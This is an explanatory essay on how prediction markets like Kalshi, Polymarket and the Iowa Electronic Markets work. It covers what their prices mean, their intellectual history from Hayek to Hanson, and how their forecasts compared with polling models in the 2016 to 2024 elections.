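# Prediction markets as a source of information, and what sports betting has done to them

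## What is a prediction market, and what does its price mean?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. The standard product, an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Until the outcome is known, the contract trades between 1 and 99 cents, and people commonly read its price as a forecast. A price of 62 cents, for example, is taken to mean a 62% chance, called the contract's implied probability. The events can be elections, interest rates, hurricanes, film awards or football games. In the United States, event contracts count as derivatives, like futures on wheat or oil, so a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates them. The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) gives "prediction markets" as the common name for the markets in these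 contracts.

The University of Iowa opened the first American prediction market, the Iowa Electronic Markets, in 1988 as a small research exchange. According to NexusFi, a site for traders, the exchange has relied on a CFTC no-action letter since 1993. Such a letter is a promise by the agency's staff not to pursue a venue that lacks full registration. PredictIt, a real-money political market, opened in 2014. It charges high fees, taking 10% of the profit on a winning trade and 5% of withdrawals, according to Prediction Hunt, a comparison site.

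Kalshi became the first exchange dedicated to event contracts when the CFTC licensed it in 2020, and it is now the largest one the agency regulates, according to *Prediction markets*, an industry survey by Gerlacher and Cohen (2026). *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, counting each contract as $1 whatever the buyer paid. Its volume for all of 2025 was $23.8 billion. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, runs two exchanges: an international one on a blockchain, officially closed to Americans, and a newer US one under CFTC rules.

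On two well-known forecasting sites, users don't bet real money. Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines and scores their forecasts. Manifold users trade with play money.

### From listing to payout

An exchange can list a contract, such as one on whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting, without advance approval. The exchange certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the rules, and the agency can call a 90-day review if it doubts that. Gerlacher and Cohen report that exchanges used to list about five event contracts a year this way, and certified about 1,600 in 2025.

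The certified terms matter more than the headline question because they determine who gets paid. Kalshi's *FEDDECISION*, the terms for this contract, makes the Federal Reserve the source for the outcome. Trading stops at 1:55 pm Eastern time, five minutes before the Fed usually publishes its decision, and Kalshi checks the result at 2:05 pm. It pays no later than the following day unless it opens a review. If the Fed cancels the meeting, the "no change" contract resolves to Yes and every other contract on that meeting resolves to No. An older set of terms, Kalshi's *Contract Terms and Conditions*, covers bets on whether the rate will be above or below some level. Those bets resolve to No if the rate lands exactly on the level or the data is missing. Strictly, then, the price is an estimate of the chance that a written condition comes true. The difference between that condition and the headline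 question hardly matters for a Fed meeting, but it matters a good deal for vaguer questions, where it can lead to disputes over resolution.

Contracts are created in pairs. In the Cato Institute interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, the economist describes splitting a sum of cash into two assets, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it does not. For example, one trader pays 62 cents for Yes, another pays 38 cents for No, and the clearing house holds the dollar until it pays the full amount to the winner. Kalshi's rulebook requires both traders to cover their maximum loss when they trade, so neither can end up owing money they don't have.

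The two traders find each other through an order book, a list of standing offers. A maker adds an offer to the list, and a taker accepts one already there. Kalshi's system fills the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest. Suppose makers are offering 100 Yes contracts at 62 cents and 300 more at 63. A taker who wants 150 and will pay up to 63 gets 100 at 62 and 50 at 63, and the cheapest Yes contract left then costs 63 cents. Traders' opinions affect the price as they buy up the offers they think are too cheap.

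Now suppose a trader believes that the chance of a cut is 70%, and buys the 100 contracts at 62 cents for $62. If the cut comes, the contracts pay $100, a profit of $38. If it does not, the trader loses the $62. By the trader's own reckoning the expected profit is

0.70 × $38 − 0.30 × $62 = $26.60 − $18.60 = $8.00,

or 8 cents a contract, which is simply the gap between 70 and 62.

Kalshi charges takers a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, according to InGame's (2026) comparison of platforms. The fee is highest at 50 cents and falls as the price moves towards zero or $1. On this trade it is about $1.65, which reduces the expected profit to $6.35. An earlier Kalshi schedule, *Trading Fees*, exempted makers' resting orders. According to Kalshi's *Fees*, makers now pay a quarter of the taker's rate in some markets, and only if the order trades. On Polymarket's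 US exchange, a taker would pay a fee of about $1.18 for the same purchase.

With the fee included, our trader gains from buying at any price up to 68 cents, but at 69 the total cost exceeds 70. Someone who puts the chance at 63% has no reason to buy at 62, because the fee would cancel the expected gain. So a price can stay a cent or two away from a well-informed opinion because no one would profit from correcting it. Fees can also create larger differences between markets. In a calculation cited by Gerlacher and Cohen, the statistician Harry Crane found that differences in fees alone spread Kamala Harris's odds in 2024 from about 46% to 52% across four markets.

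All of this assumes that the trader's 70% estimate is right. If the true chance is 62%, the trader's expected loss is the $1.65 fee. The trader can also sell the contracts to someone else before the meeting, and many trades are bets on where the price will go next week rather than on the event.

### How an exchange differs from a sportsbook

A sportsbook, or bookmaker, sets its own odds, takes the other side of each customer's bet, and pays winners with its own money. On an exchange, traders set the prices by posting offers, the losing trader's money pays the winner, and the company collects a fee whoever wins.

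The difference between sportsbooks and exchanges is clearest in how they treat people who keep winning. A successful customer costs a sportsbook money, and Gerlacher and Cohen note that sportsbooks protect themselves by moving their odds quickly and limiting customers who consistently beat them. An exchange loses nothing when a trader wins. The losses fall on the makers, who cannot ban anyone. Gerlacher and Cohen give the example of a maker who has posted an offer to sell "Lakers lose" contracts when news breaks that a star player is injured. The offer is now too cheap, and whoever sees the news first can buy it before the maker withdraws it. This is a routine loss for the maker, but it makes the price more useful to readers, because the person with the news moves the price by trading on it and can do so again the next day. Sportsbook odds also respond to well-informed bets, but the bookmaker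 decides how much of that betting to allow.

In practice, the distinction between an exchange and a sportsbook is less clear. Few exchange traders bet against another amateur. They often trade with a market maker, a professional firm such as Susquehanna or Jump that offers to buy and sell all day and profits from the difference between its two prices. Kalshi also has its own trading arm, which makes offers even at a loss. When a customer trades with that arm, a Kalshi company is on the other side of the bet, much as a sportsbook would be. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara says that the arm gets no inside information and has to compete on price with every other market maker. That competition is a real difference from a bookmaker, whose customers see no rival offers on the same screen. Gerlacher and Cohen list the policing of separations like the one between Kalshi and its trading arm among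 the subjects that researchers have yet to examine.

### Whose belief is the price?

When a contract's price is 62 cents, the traders' average estimate of the event's probability may not be 62%. The econometrician Charles Manski showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), first circulated in 2004, by working out what the price would be if traders disagreed, had limited budgets and cared only about expected profit.

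A prediction market's price can differ from its traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each and care only about expected profit, so each spends the full $100 on whichever side seems even slightly underpriced. Sixty-two of them put the chance of the event at 65%, and the other 38 put it at 10%, for an average of 44%. At a price of 62 cents, the 62 optimists spend $6,200 on Yes and get 10,000 contracts. The 38 pessimists spend $3,800 on No, at 38 cents, and also get 10,000. The numbers match, so the market balances at 62 cents, 18 points above the average belief.

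If 62 of the 100 traders are instead 99% sure of the event and the other 38 think it 60% likely, the average belief becomes 84%. The price is still 62 cents, because the number of traders on each side and the amount they spend haven't changed.

Under Manski's assumptions, the price settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies, regardless of how much more likely they think it is. From a price P, we can therefore infer only that the average belief lies between P² and 2P − P². That range is 38% to 86% at 62 cents, and 25% to 75% at 50 cents. It narrows near the extremes, so at 95 cents the average belief must be above 90%. It doesn't help if traders learn from the price and revise their beliefs towards it, because the price stays the same as long as nobody's belief crosses from one side of it to the other.

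*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring." It argued that the case for prediction markets had always been that prices predict well, and that Manski had neither disputed this nor offered a better way of pooling what people know. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the price should predict well if it is not an average of what the traders believe.

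Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, took the objection more seriously and went after the assumption that people bet everything on a hair's difference. Most people dislike risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz first gave their traders what economists call logarithmic utility, which means that doubling one's wealth is worth the same to rich and poor. Such a trader buys

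wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

contracts, so the size of the bet grows in step with the size of the disagreement. With that one change the price equals the average belief exactly, provided that wealth and opinion are unrelated. In the example with 62 traders at 65% and 38 at 10%, the price drops from 62 cents to 44. Each optimist now buys about 85 Yes contracts and each pessimist, having the bigger quarrel with the price, about 138 No contracts, and the totals match. If the richer traders do hold different views, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth. That may be an improvement, if being right is how they got rich. Another economist, Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, reached the logarithmic result independently.

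Real traders are unlikely to have exactly this attitude to risk, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also simulated others. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. It was larger near 0 and 100 cents and when opinions were further apart, and Manski's traders consistently produced the largest gaps. Bolder traders moved the price from the average belief towards 50 cents, while more cautious ones moved it towards 0 or 100 cents.

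Wolfers and Zitzewitz's field evidence is more limited. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which distributions of belief could produce both numbers. For all the attitudes to risk they tried, the average estimate of Bush's chances was between 54% and 59%. They also compared exchange prices for American football games with 1.4 million probability estimates from a free contest. The prices closely followed the contestants' average estimate, and were more extreme where the two differed. But the contestants and poll respondents were not the people trading, and an analysis of a second survey, about the stock market, suggested a noticeably different degree of caution.

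The reply therefore suggests that large gaps between the price and the average belief are unusual, but it doesn't rule them out. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that their conclusion may not hold when opinion is split into two opposing groups, as it is among the 100 traders above. The price is a fair approximation of the average belief in the middle of the range, but it needs more careful interpretation for long shots and near-certainties.

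### Calibration and the Brier score

Most readers, though, want to know about the event rather than the traders. Even a perfect average of the traders' beliefs is no use if those beliefs are wrong. No theory of trading can settle whether they are, so we have to compare prices with outcomes.

A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether a 62% forecast was accurate, because the forecast allows for either result. Testing accuracy therefore takes many forecasts. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) describes prices as calibrated if contracts that trade at 62 cents resolve to Yes about 62% of the time. One could check this with 500 contracts that stood at 62 cents a week before the outcome. If 310 of them paid out, the rate is 62%, and the prices were calibrated. If 375 paid out, the rate is 75%, and the prices were 13 points too low. Le finds errors of this kind in political markets,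 where prices sit too close to 50 cents.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.62 scores (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144 if the event happens and (0.62 − 0)² = 0.384 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% for every event gives 0.25. The football contest used the same rule on a different scale, awarding 100 points minus 400 times the squared difference. Its organizers told contestants they had chosen the rule because stating one's honest probability gives the best expected score.

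Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it while knowing nothing about any particular event. Of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data that had resolved by the end of 2025, 38.1% ended in Yes. Someone who gave this base rate, about 38%, as the forecast for every contract would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which events were more likely.

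Two calibrated forecasters can differ in how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the Brier score, on which lower is better, reflects the difference. Suppose 380 of 1,000 contracts end in Yes. A forecaster who always answers 38% is calibrated and scores 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236. A better-informed forecaster answers 90% for 350 of the contracts, of which 315 end in Yes, and 10% for the other 650, of which 65 do. This forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.09.

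A Brier score means little without the base rate. In Le's data, 24.0% of Kalshi's weather contracts ended in Yes, against 41.3% of its sports contracts. Forecasting the base rate for every contract would have scored 0.182 on weather and 0.242 on sports. A market that scored 0.20 would therefore have done better than the base rate on sports but worse on weather.

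## Why did economists expect markets to gather scattered knowledge?

Economists expected market prices to make accurate forecasts long before they had enough prices to check. Their main reason came from Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which was written as an argument against central planning.

Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and soon out of date. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts can't reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences are often what matters. So the people on the spot have to make the decisions. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they can learn most of it from prices.

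Hayek's example was tin. If a mine shuts or someone finds a new use for the metal, the few buyers who know about it compete for what is left, and the price rises. Everyone else who uses tin then has a reason to use less of it or switch to a substitute, which becomes scarcer in turn, and almost none of them need to know why the price rose.

This argument is about coordination, though, not forecasting. A manufacturer can respond to a higher tin price without knowing its cause, but someone reading the price of an event contract wants to know the chance of one particular event. Ordinary prices seldom isolate that. The price of orange juice for delivery next spring depends partly on whether traders expect a frost in Florida, and Hanson, in *Futarchy*, cites such prices as an improvement on government weather forecasts. But the price also depends on how much juice people will want to drink. A contract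 that pays $1 if there is a frost removes the other influences, and whoever writes the contract can choose which event it covers.

Hayek's argument about tin doesn't explain why well-informed people would trade event contracts. Tin buyers reveal what they know because they need tin, but most people who trade an event contract have no use for it except to win, and whatever one trader gains, another loses. In the Cato Institute interview, Hanson said that Hayek's point ignores the differences between kinds of market. Hanson thinks betting markets are unusually good at gathering information, and bases this mainly on their record.

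### The claimed advantages over polls and committees

Advocates claimed that a market would pay people for being right, give more weight to those who were more confident, and update its forecast continuously.

The argument about payment is that traders lose money when they are wrong, while pundits and poll respondents lose nothing. Wishful thinking is also common. Before the close US election of 1976, about four in five supporters of each candidate expected their own side to win. Hanson argues that people who know they are ignorant stay out of a market, and those who don't know it lose money until they leave. The prospect of profit also gives traders a reason to look for information.

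When a committee votes by a show of hands, a member who is nearly certain counts the same as one who is guessing, but in a market a confident trader can buy more contracts. Whether traders do so depends on their attitude to risk, the point on which Wolfers and Zitzewitz disagreed with Manski. Wealthy traders can also buy more, whether or not they are well informed.

A market price can move as soon as one person trades on the news, while a poll takes days and a committee has to meet. In his 1996 essay *Policy Markets*, Hanson added that anyone can contribute to a market, however inarticulate or poorly qualified.

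### The Iowa market of 1988

In 1988, three University of Iowa economists, Robert Forsythe, George Neumann and Forrest Nelson, had lunch the day after Jesse Jackson beat Michael Dukakis by a wide margin in Michigan's Democratic primary. The polls had been badly wrong. *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets*, a June 2026 CNN article by Morrow, reports that they asked each other how they would predict an election and, as economists, thought of running a market.

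The market opened on June 1. The university's lawyers were worried about gambling and securities law, and an exemption would have come too late for the election. So the founders relied on an Iowa statute that permits betting pools among employees, and admitted only members of the university. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) reports that 192 people joined and put in a total of $4,967, or roughly $25 each. The largest profit was $13.54.

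The first Iowa contracts paid out by vote share rather than all or nothing. For $2.50, a trader bought a bundle of four shares, one each in George Bush, Dukakis, Jackson and the rest of the field. After the election, each share paid $2.50 times that candidate's fraction of the popular vote. A Bush share trading at $1.33 therefore implied that Bush would get about 53% of the vote (1.33 ÷ 2.50). The founders preferred this design because it predicted the margin as well as the winner, and because a contract on the winner alone might have stopped trading in a runaway race.

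On the eve of the election, the prices implied 53.2% for Bush and 45.2% for Dukakis. Bush got 53.2% and Dukakis 45.4%. To compare the market with polls, Forsythe and colleagues measured Bush's lead as a share of the two main candidates' combined support. The market prices implied a lead of 8.1 points, and the actual lead was 7.9. The final polls from six national organizations showed leads ranging from 4.2 to 11.6 points, and each missed by more than a point.

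That is a striking result for $4,967, but the comparison overstates the market's advantage. The six polls average to a lead of 8.5 points, 0.7 from the actual result. The pollsters had also finished interviewing one to three days before the market's final prices. During the interviews, the lead implied by the market averaged between 6.9 and 7.2 points, slightly further from the result than the average of the polls. The market therefore beat each individual poll but did not clearly beat their average.

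Forsythe and colleagues also asked whether the traders were just copying the polls. If they were, a surprising poll should have moved the price on the day it came out. From September to the election, they found no statistically significant effect. Over the whole campaign they found a borderline effect, which came entirely from a single poll on August 25, the day that students and staff returned to campus and trading revived. They concluded that polls did not drive the market, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

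The return to campus also showed that prices could not update continuously when hardly anyone was there to react to the news. The market was open around the clock, but traders exchanged only three shares between August 15 and 21, the week that included the Republican convention.

The traders were mostly male, well educated and more Republican than the country as a whole, and their political preferences affected how they traded. Forsythe and colleagues argued that the price was still accurate because a biased average trader does not matter much if enough unbiased ones, whom they called marginal traders, are active near the going price. When partisans push a price too high, marginal traders sell to them, which brings the price back down. This explanation fills a gap in Hayek's account. Forsythe and colleagues point out that he never clearly specified how a market could work when its participants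 knew so little.

### Hanson's bets on disputed claims

Robin Hanson proposed markets, called idea futures, in which anyone could bet on how a scientific dispute would eventually be settled. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he argued that universities reward people for being popular and telling a good story, and too rarely for being right. He dates his idea to the autumn of 1988, but acknowledges in *Idea Futures* (1996) that others had published similar ones before.

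One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to take the bet or let the 20% estimate stand.

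Hanson also described how such a market could pay for research. In an invented example, a foundation wants to know the mass of a particle called the neutrino, and subsidizes a market on it instead of choosing a laboratory to fund. Traders put the chance that the mass exceeds a certain level at about 5%. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment and privately learns that the chance is at most 0.1%, when the market price implies 4%. The laboratory bets against the high mass, which lowers the price to 2.5%, and then publishes its results. Once other scientists are convinced and the price has fallen to 0.7%, the laboratory sells its bets for a gain of $400,000.

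The foundation's subsidy would go to an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices based on what it already holds. It loses money only to traders who move the price towards the final verdict. The people who want an answer therefore choose the question, and their money goes to the traders who help answer it.

Idea futures need a verdict that both sides will accept, and scientists can be slow to reach one. Hanson replied that traders needn't wait for it, since Wegener or his children could have sold the bets at a profit as opinion shifted. But a bettor who is right 50 years early still gains little until opinion shifts. Hanson admitted that he didn't know how often scientific opinion converges, and suggested checking how old disputes had turned out.

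He also complained that the law allowed betting markets to produce good estimates for horse races and football teams, but not for important questions in science. He thought science bets would be safer than most gambling because they were too slow to satisfy compulsive gamblers.

### Using markets to choose policies

By 1996 Hanson was applying the idea to government. *Policy Markets* describes the Iowa questions as only indirectly relevant to policy, because traders bet on who would win an election and not on what the winner would do. Hanson proposed bets that are called off unless a stated condition holds. Bets on war that are called off if Bill Clinton loses give the chance of war under Clinton, and bets called off if he wins give the chance of war under someone else.

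Ordinary contracts can yield the same estimates. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Clinton wins and a war follows costs 3 cents, and one that pays $1 if Clinton wins costs 60 cents. The implied chance of war under Clinton is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If the matching prices for a Clinton defeat are 4 cents and 40 cents, the implied chance is 10%. A voter who wants peace then has a reason to prefer Clinton, provided that the difference reflects what each president would do and not another factor that affects both the election and the risk of war.

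Hanson later used this idea to design a form of government he named futarchy, described in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs* (Hanson, 2013). Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the measure.

### The Policy Analysis Market

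In 2003 the US government came within months of trying markets on foreign policy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, hired a company called Net Exchange to build the Policy Analysis Market, with Hanson among the designers. *The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, describes five contracts for each major Middle Eastern country, on subjects such as its economic health and civil stability. Five more covered global matters, including deaths from terrorism. Traders could also nominate yes-or-no questions about near-term events, which the operators would approve or reject.

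The designers wanted conditional knowledge. An expert on Jordan might have a good idea of how a long war in Iraq would affect the monarchy without knowing whether the war would be long. The market therefore let traders bet on combinations of events. There were so many combinations that few people would be trading any one of them, even with the planned 10,000 traders, so Hanson devised an automatic market maker that could trade with traders one at a time.

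On July 28, 2003, days before registration was due to open, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan called a press conference. The market's website gave examples of possible contracts, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). DARPA had spent about $600,000 on it, and the White House wanted $8 million more over two years for the wider program. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had first learned of the market from that morning's newspaper.

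The senators also had practical objections. Wyden thought the evidence for such forecasts was sketchy, and warned that terrorists could bet on their own attacks for profit or place bets to mislead the authorities. A bet on a real attack would raise the price and so provide a warning. A misleading bet would make the price less accurate, but the terrorist would risk losing money. Still, either bet would have been hard to trace, because under the market's design only a bank would have known who the traders were.

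The main objection was moral, however, and better forecasts would not have answered it. Wyden said that an academic discussion of whether markets can predict "misses the central point," which was that betting on terrorism is wrong. So the cancellation doesn't show whether the market would have worked. Hanson (2007), in *The Policy Analysis Market*, called the market a thwarted experiment.

### What the 2008 statement asked for

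The best-known case for prediction markets, *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008), appeared five years later in the journal *Science*. It followed a longer version, *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Litan, Zitzewitz and colleagues, 2007), whose signatories also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Press accounts disagree about how many people wrote the *Science* article. Morrow gives 19 economists, and Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026) gives 22. The article itself lists 22 authors, at least two of whom, Saul Levmore and Cass Sunstein, were law professors. The lower figure may come from the authors' affiliations, which the journal numbered from 1 to 19.

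Arrow and colleagues called the range of uses "virtually limitless," but their claims about accuracy were more careful. They wrote that market prices could improve poll-based forecasts, companies' forecasts of printer sales and official weather forecasts. A price can improve another forecast without being more accurate on its own. They also acknowledged a lively debate about biases in the prices.

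Their evidence that decision-makers already used these markets was uneven. They listed companies such as Google and Hewlett-Packard, as well as the Department of Defense, but the source they cited for the department appears to be the design paper for the Policy Analysis Market, which never opened.

The obstacle, as they saw it, was gambling law. Only the Iowa market had a no-action letter, which they date to February 1992, a year earlier than NexusFi does. They asked the CFTC for a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a market would be clearly legal, and asked Congress to make it override state and federal gambling laws. Three groups would qualify:

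- non-profit research institutions
- government agencies doing similar research
- businesses and non-profits running markets only for their own staff and contractors

The exchanges would be non-profit, with modest fees and no brokers or paid advisers. Each participant could deposit only a modest sum, "perhaps something like $2000 per year." This limit would have applied to deposits, so a trader could have bet the same $2,000 many times, although Morrow describes it as a cap on wagers. Contracts could cover any "economically meaningful event," which would "presumably not include contracts on the outcomes of sports events."

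Kalshi, a company that takes sports bets from the general public, would not have qualified. But Arrow and colleagues thought small, non-profit markets could serve as proofs of concept for larger markets under other rules. They wanted rules that would admit "socially valuable" markets and keep out gambling, though they did not define "economically meaningful" or argue that sports prices are uninformative. Wolfers and Hanson, who both signed the article, now disagree about whether the sports betting is a problem.

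### When is a forecast useful?

The founders' arguments imply a better test than "economically meaningful." A forecast is useful if it is accurate, adds to what people already knew, and could change a decision. Iowa's founders set out to show that market forecasts were accurate. The claim that prices improve on polls and official forecasts concerns the second condition. The third comes from Hanson, who told Morrow that information is valuable because it informs decisions.

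Suppose a town can spend $100,000 on barriers that would prevent $1 million of flood damage. The barriers are worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 10%. The weather service puts it at 20%, so the town plans to buy them. A market price of 20 cents would add no information, and a price of 30 cents would add some without changing the decision, but a price of 5 cents would change it. If 5% is right, going without the barriers costs the town $50,000 on average instead of $100,000. If the weather service was right, going without them costs $200,000 on average, so an inaccurate forecast that changes a decision can be worse than no forecast.

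The Iowa market's final forecast in 1988 was accurate, but it added little to an average of the polls. By the eve of the election, few people still had decisions to make that it could affect.

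## Do market prices forecast better than polls, experts and AI models?

A market price can add information to another forecast even if it is less accurate, and a more accurate price doesn't always add more. Suppose a polling model and a market each cover two races, and the Democrat wins both. The model gave the Democrats 90% and 40%, for a Brier score of 0.185. The market gave them 40% and 80% and scored 0.200, which is worse. Averaging the two gives 65% and 60% and a score of 0.141, better than either, because the model and the market made their larger errors in different races. A market that repeated the model's numbers would have scored 0.185, better than the actual market, but would have added nothing to the model.

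Most published comparisons report only which forecast was more accurate. Far fewer check whether the price improved on what its rival already provided.

### Polls are not forecasts

The best-known evidence for election markets comes from Iowa. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), Berg, Nelson and Rietz compared each of 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the Iowa market's vote-share forecast at the time. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Its advantage was clearest more than 100 days before the election.

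Erikson and Wlezien replied in the same year, in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, that this was the wrong comparison. A poll measures how people would vote today, and in past campaigns large leads have tended to shrink before election day. When Erikson and Wlezien discounted the leads to account for this, forecasts based on the polls beat the Iowa prices.

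The objection seems right. The Iowa traders could read the polls too, so the 74% is mostly evidence that they read them better than someone who takes each poll at face value. A fairer comparison is with a model that averages many polls, allows for their past errors and produces a probability. The remaining election comparisons mostly use models of this kind.

### The 2024 presidential election

In the fall of 2024, betting markets put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading poll-based models. Critics said the traders were mostly young men, often cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and that the price reflected their politics. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested the prices' accuracy and the critics' explanation. Kalshi gave them anonymized records of trading in its election markets from October 4, when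 it could first list them, to election day, November 5. Purchases in that month came to $338 million.

They compared the markets with three models, published by Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, the website FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. The table gives each forecaster's average daily Brier score, where lower is better, counting only days from October 7 onward when the relevant Kalshi contract traded. Polymarket's House score covers only 16 of the 24 districts.

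| Forecaster | President | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

In the presidential race every market beat every model, but all thirty days of scores depend on a single outcome. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57%, which gives a score of (1 − 0.57)², or about 0.185 (lower is better). The models stayed near 50%, which scores about 0.25 whoever wins. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.325, and the same method would have ranked the models first.

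Trump's victory is therefore only weak evidence that the market's 57% forecast was better than a 50% forecast. He was 1.14 times as likely to win if his true chance was 57% as if it was 50%. Someone who had thought the two numbers equally likely to be right should now give the market's number about a 53% chance of being right and the other 47%.

The state results add less evidence than they seem to. Trump won all seven battleground states, and polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere, so the seven results are closer to one test than to seven. The Senate races are more informative because their results were more mixed. Democrats won the Senate races in Michigan and Wisconsin, for example, while Trump carried both states. The markets' lead over FiveThirtyEight shrinks to 0.004 in the Senate races.

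Crane and Strumpf also asked whether anyone could have made money by trusting a model over the market. Their imaginary trader buys one Kalshi contract a day in each race, on whichever side is priced below the model's probability. If the model gives Trump a 50% chance and his contract costs 57 cents, the trader buys Harris at 43. In the national race, this strategy lost 92 cents of every dollar staked when the trader followed Silver Bulletin or FiveThirtyEight, and all of it with The Economist. In the battleground states, it lost 50 cents per dollar with The Economist and 83 with FiveThirtyEight. In the Senate races, it gained 5 cents per dollar with FiveThirtyEight and lost 7 with The Economist, before fees.

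The trading test is a good one because it checks whether the model contained information that the price did not. For the national race, though, the result again depends on a single outcome. The trader who followed The Economist's model bought Harris every day and lost everything because Harris lost. If she had won, the same purchases would have more than doubled the money.

Kalshi's prices were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in 20 of the 24 House districts where it offered contracts, and someone trading on those forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi opened the contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted just $236,000. Crane and Strumpf suspect that with so little money in the market, nobody had much reason to correct the prices, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from bad luck in a single week.

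### Did the traders' politics distort the price?

The critics were right that Kalshi's election traders were unlike the electorate. About 86% were male, and just over half were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age citizens. But their politics can distort the price only if the traders differ politically from the electorate and let their politics affect their estimates. In the model Crane and Strumpf use, the distortion is the product of these two effects. Suppose that, weighted by money, the traders are 20 points more Republican than the voters, and that Republicans rate Trump's chances 10 points higher than Democrats do. Trump's price would then be 2 points too high. If the traders with most of the money ignore their politics, the distortion is zero, however unrepresentative the traders are.

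On Kalshi, the first condition held, but in the opposite direction from what the critics assumed. Most of the money came from Democratic areas. Weighted by volume, the traders' home areas voted 28% Republican. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. But people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took had no detectable relationship with the politics of their home area.

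This is good evidence against the critics' explanation, and it supports Forsythe and colleagues' account of the 1988 Iowa market, in which a minority of unbiased traders keeps bias out of the price. It is weaker evidence that the price was accurate. Zip codes are only a rough guide to a person's politics. Heavy traders who bet mainly on one side showed a partisan gap of about 5 points, although they supplied only a fifth of the heavy traders' volume. Kalshi's price also closely followed prices on Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair, so its traders may partly have been copying those markets' estimates. The findings about traders depend on records that Kalshi supplied, while the accuracy results rest mostly on public prices.

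New York's betting markets picked the winner of every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940, even though their bettors, at least in 1900, were not typical of the city. Newspapers named many of the people who bet on that year's election, and Crane and Strumpf found 80 of them in the 1900 census. All 80 were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. They were also much older than the city's population, whereas Kalshi's traders were much younger than the electorate.

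PredictIt is a partial exception. It limits each trader to $850 per contract, so no one can put in enough money to outweigh the partisans. In 2016, registered Republicans on the site placed 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, its price for Trump averaged 53%, between the models' forecasts and the larger exchanges' prices.

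### The record in 2016 and 2022

On the day before the 2016 election, contracts on a Trump win traded at 22 cents on PredictIt, implying about a 22% chance. FiveThirtyEight's model, the best-known one, gave him about a 29% chance, so it was slightly less wrong than the market. In 2022, PredictIt's traders favored the Republicans to win the Senate, but the Democrats kept it.

Neither case shows that the price was bad, since events with a 22% chance happen fairly often. But market prices favoured the loser in both of these earlier elections, which doesn't fit the view that became popular after 2024, that they predict results pollsters miss.

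### The 2026 midterms

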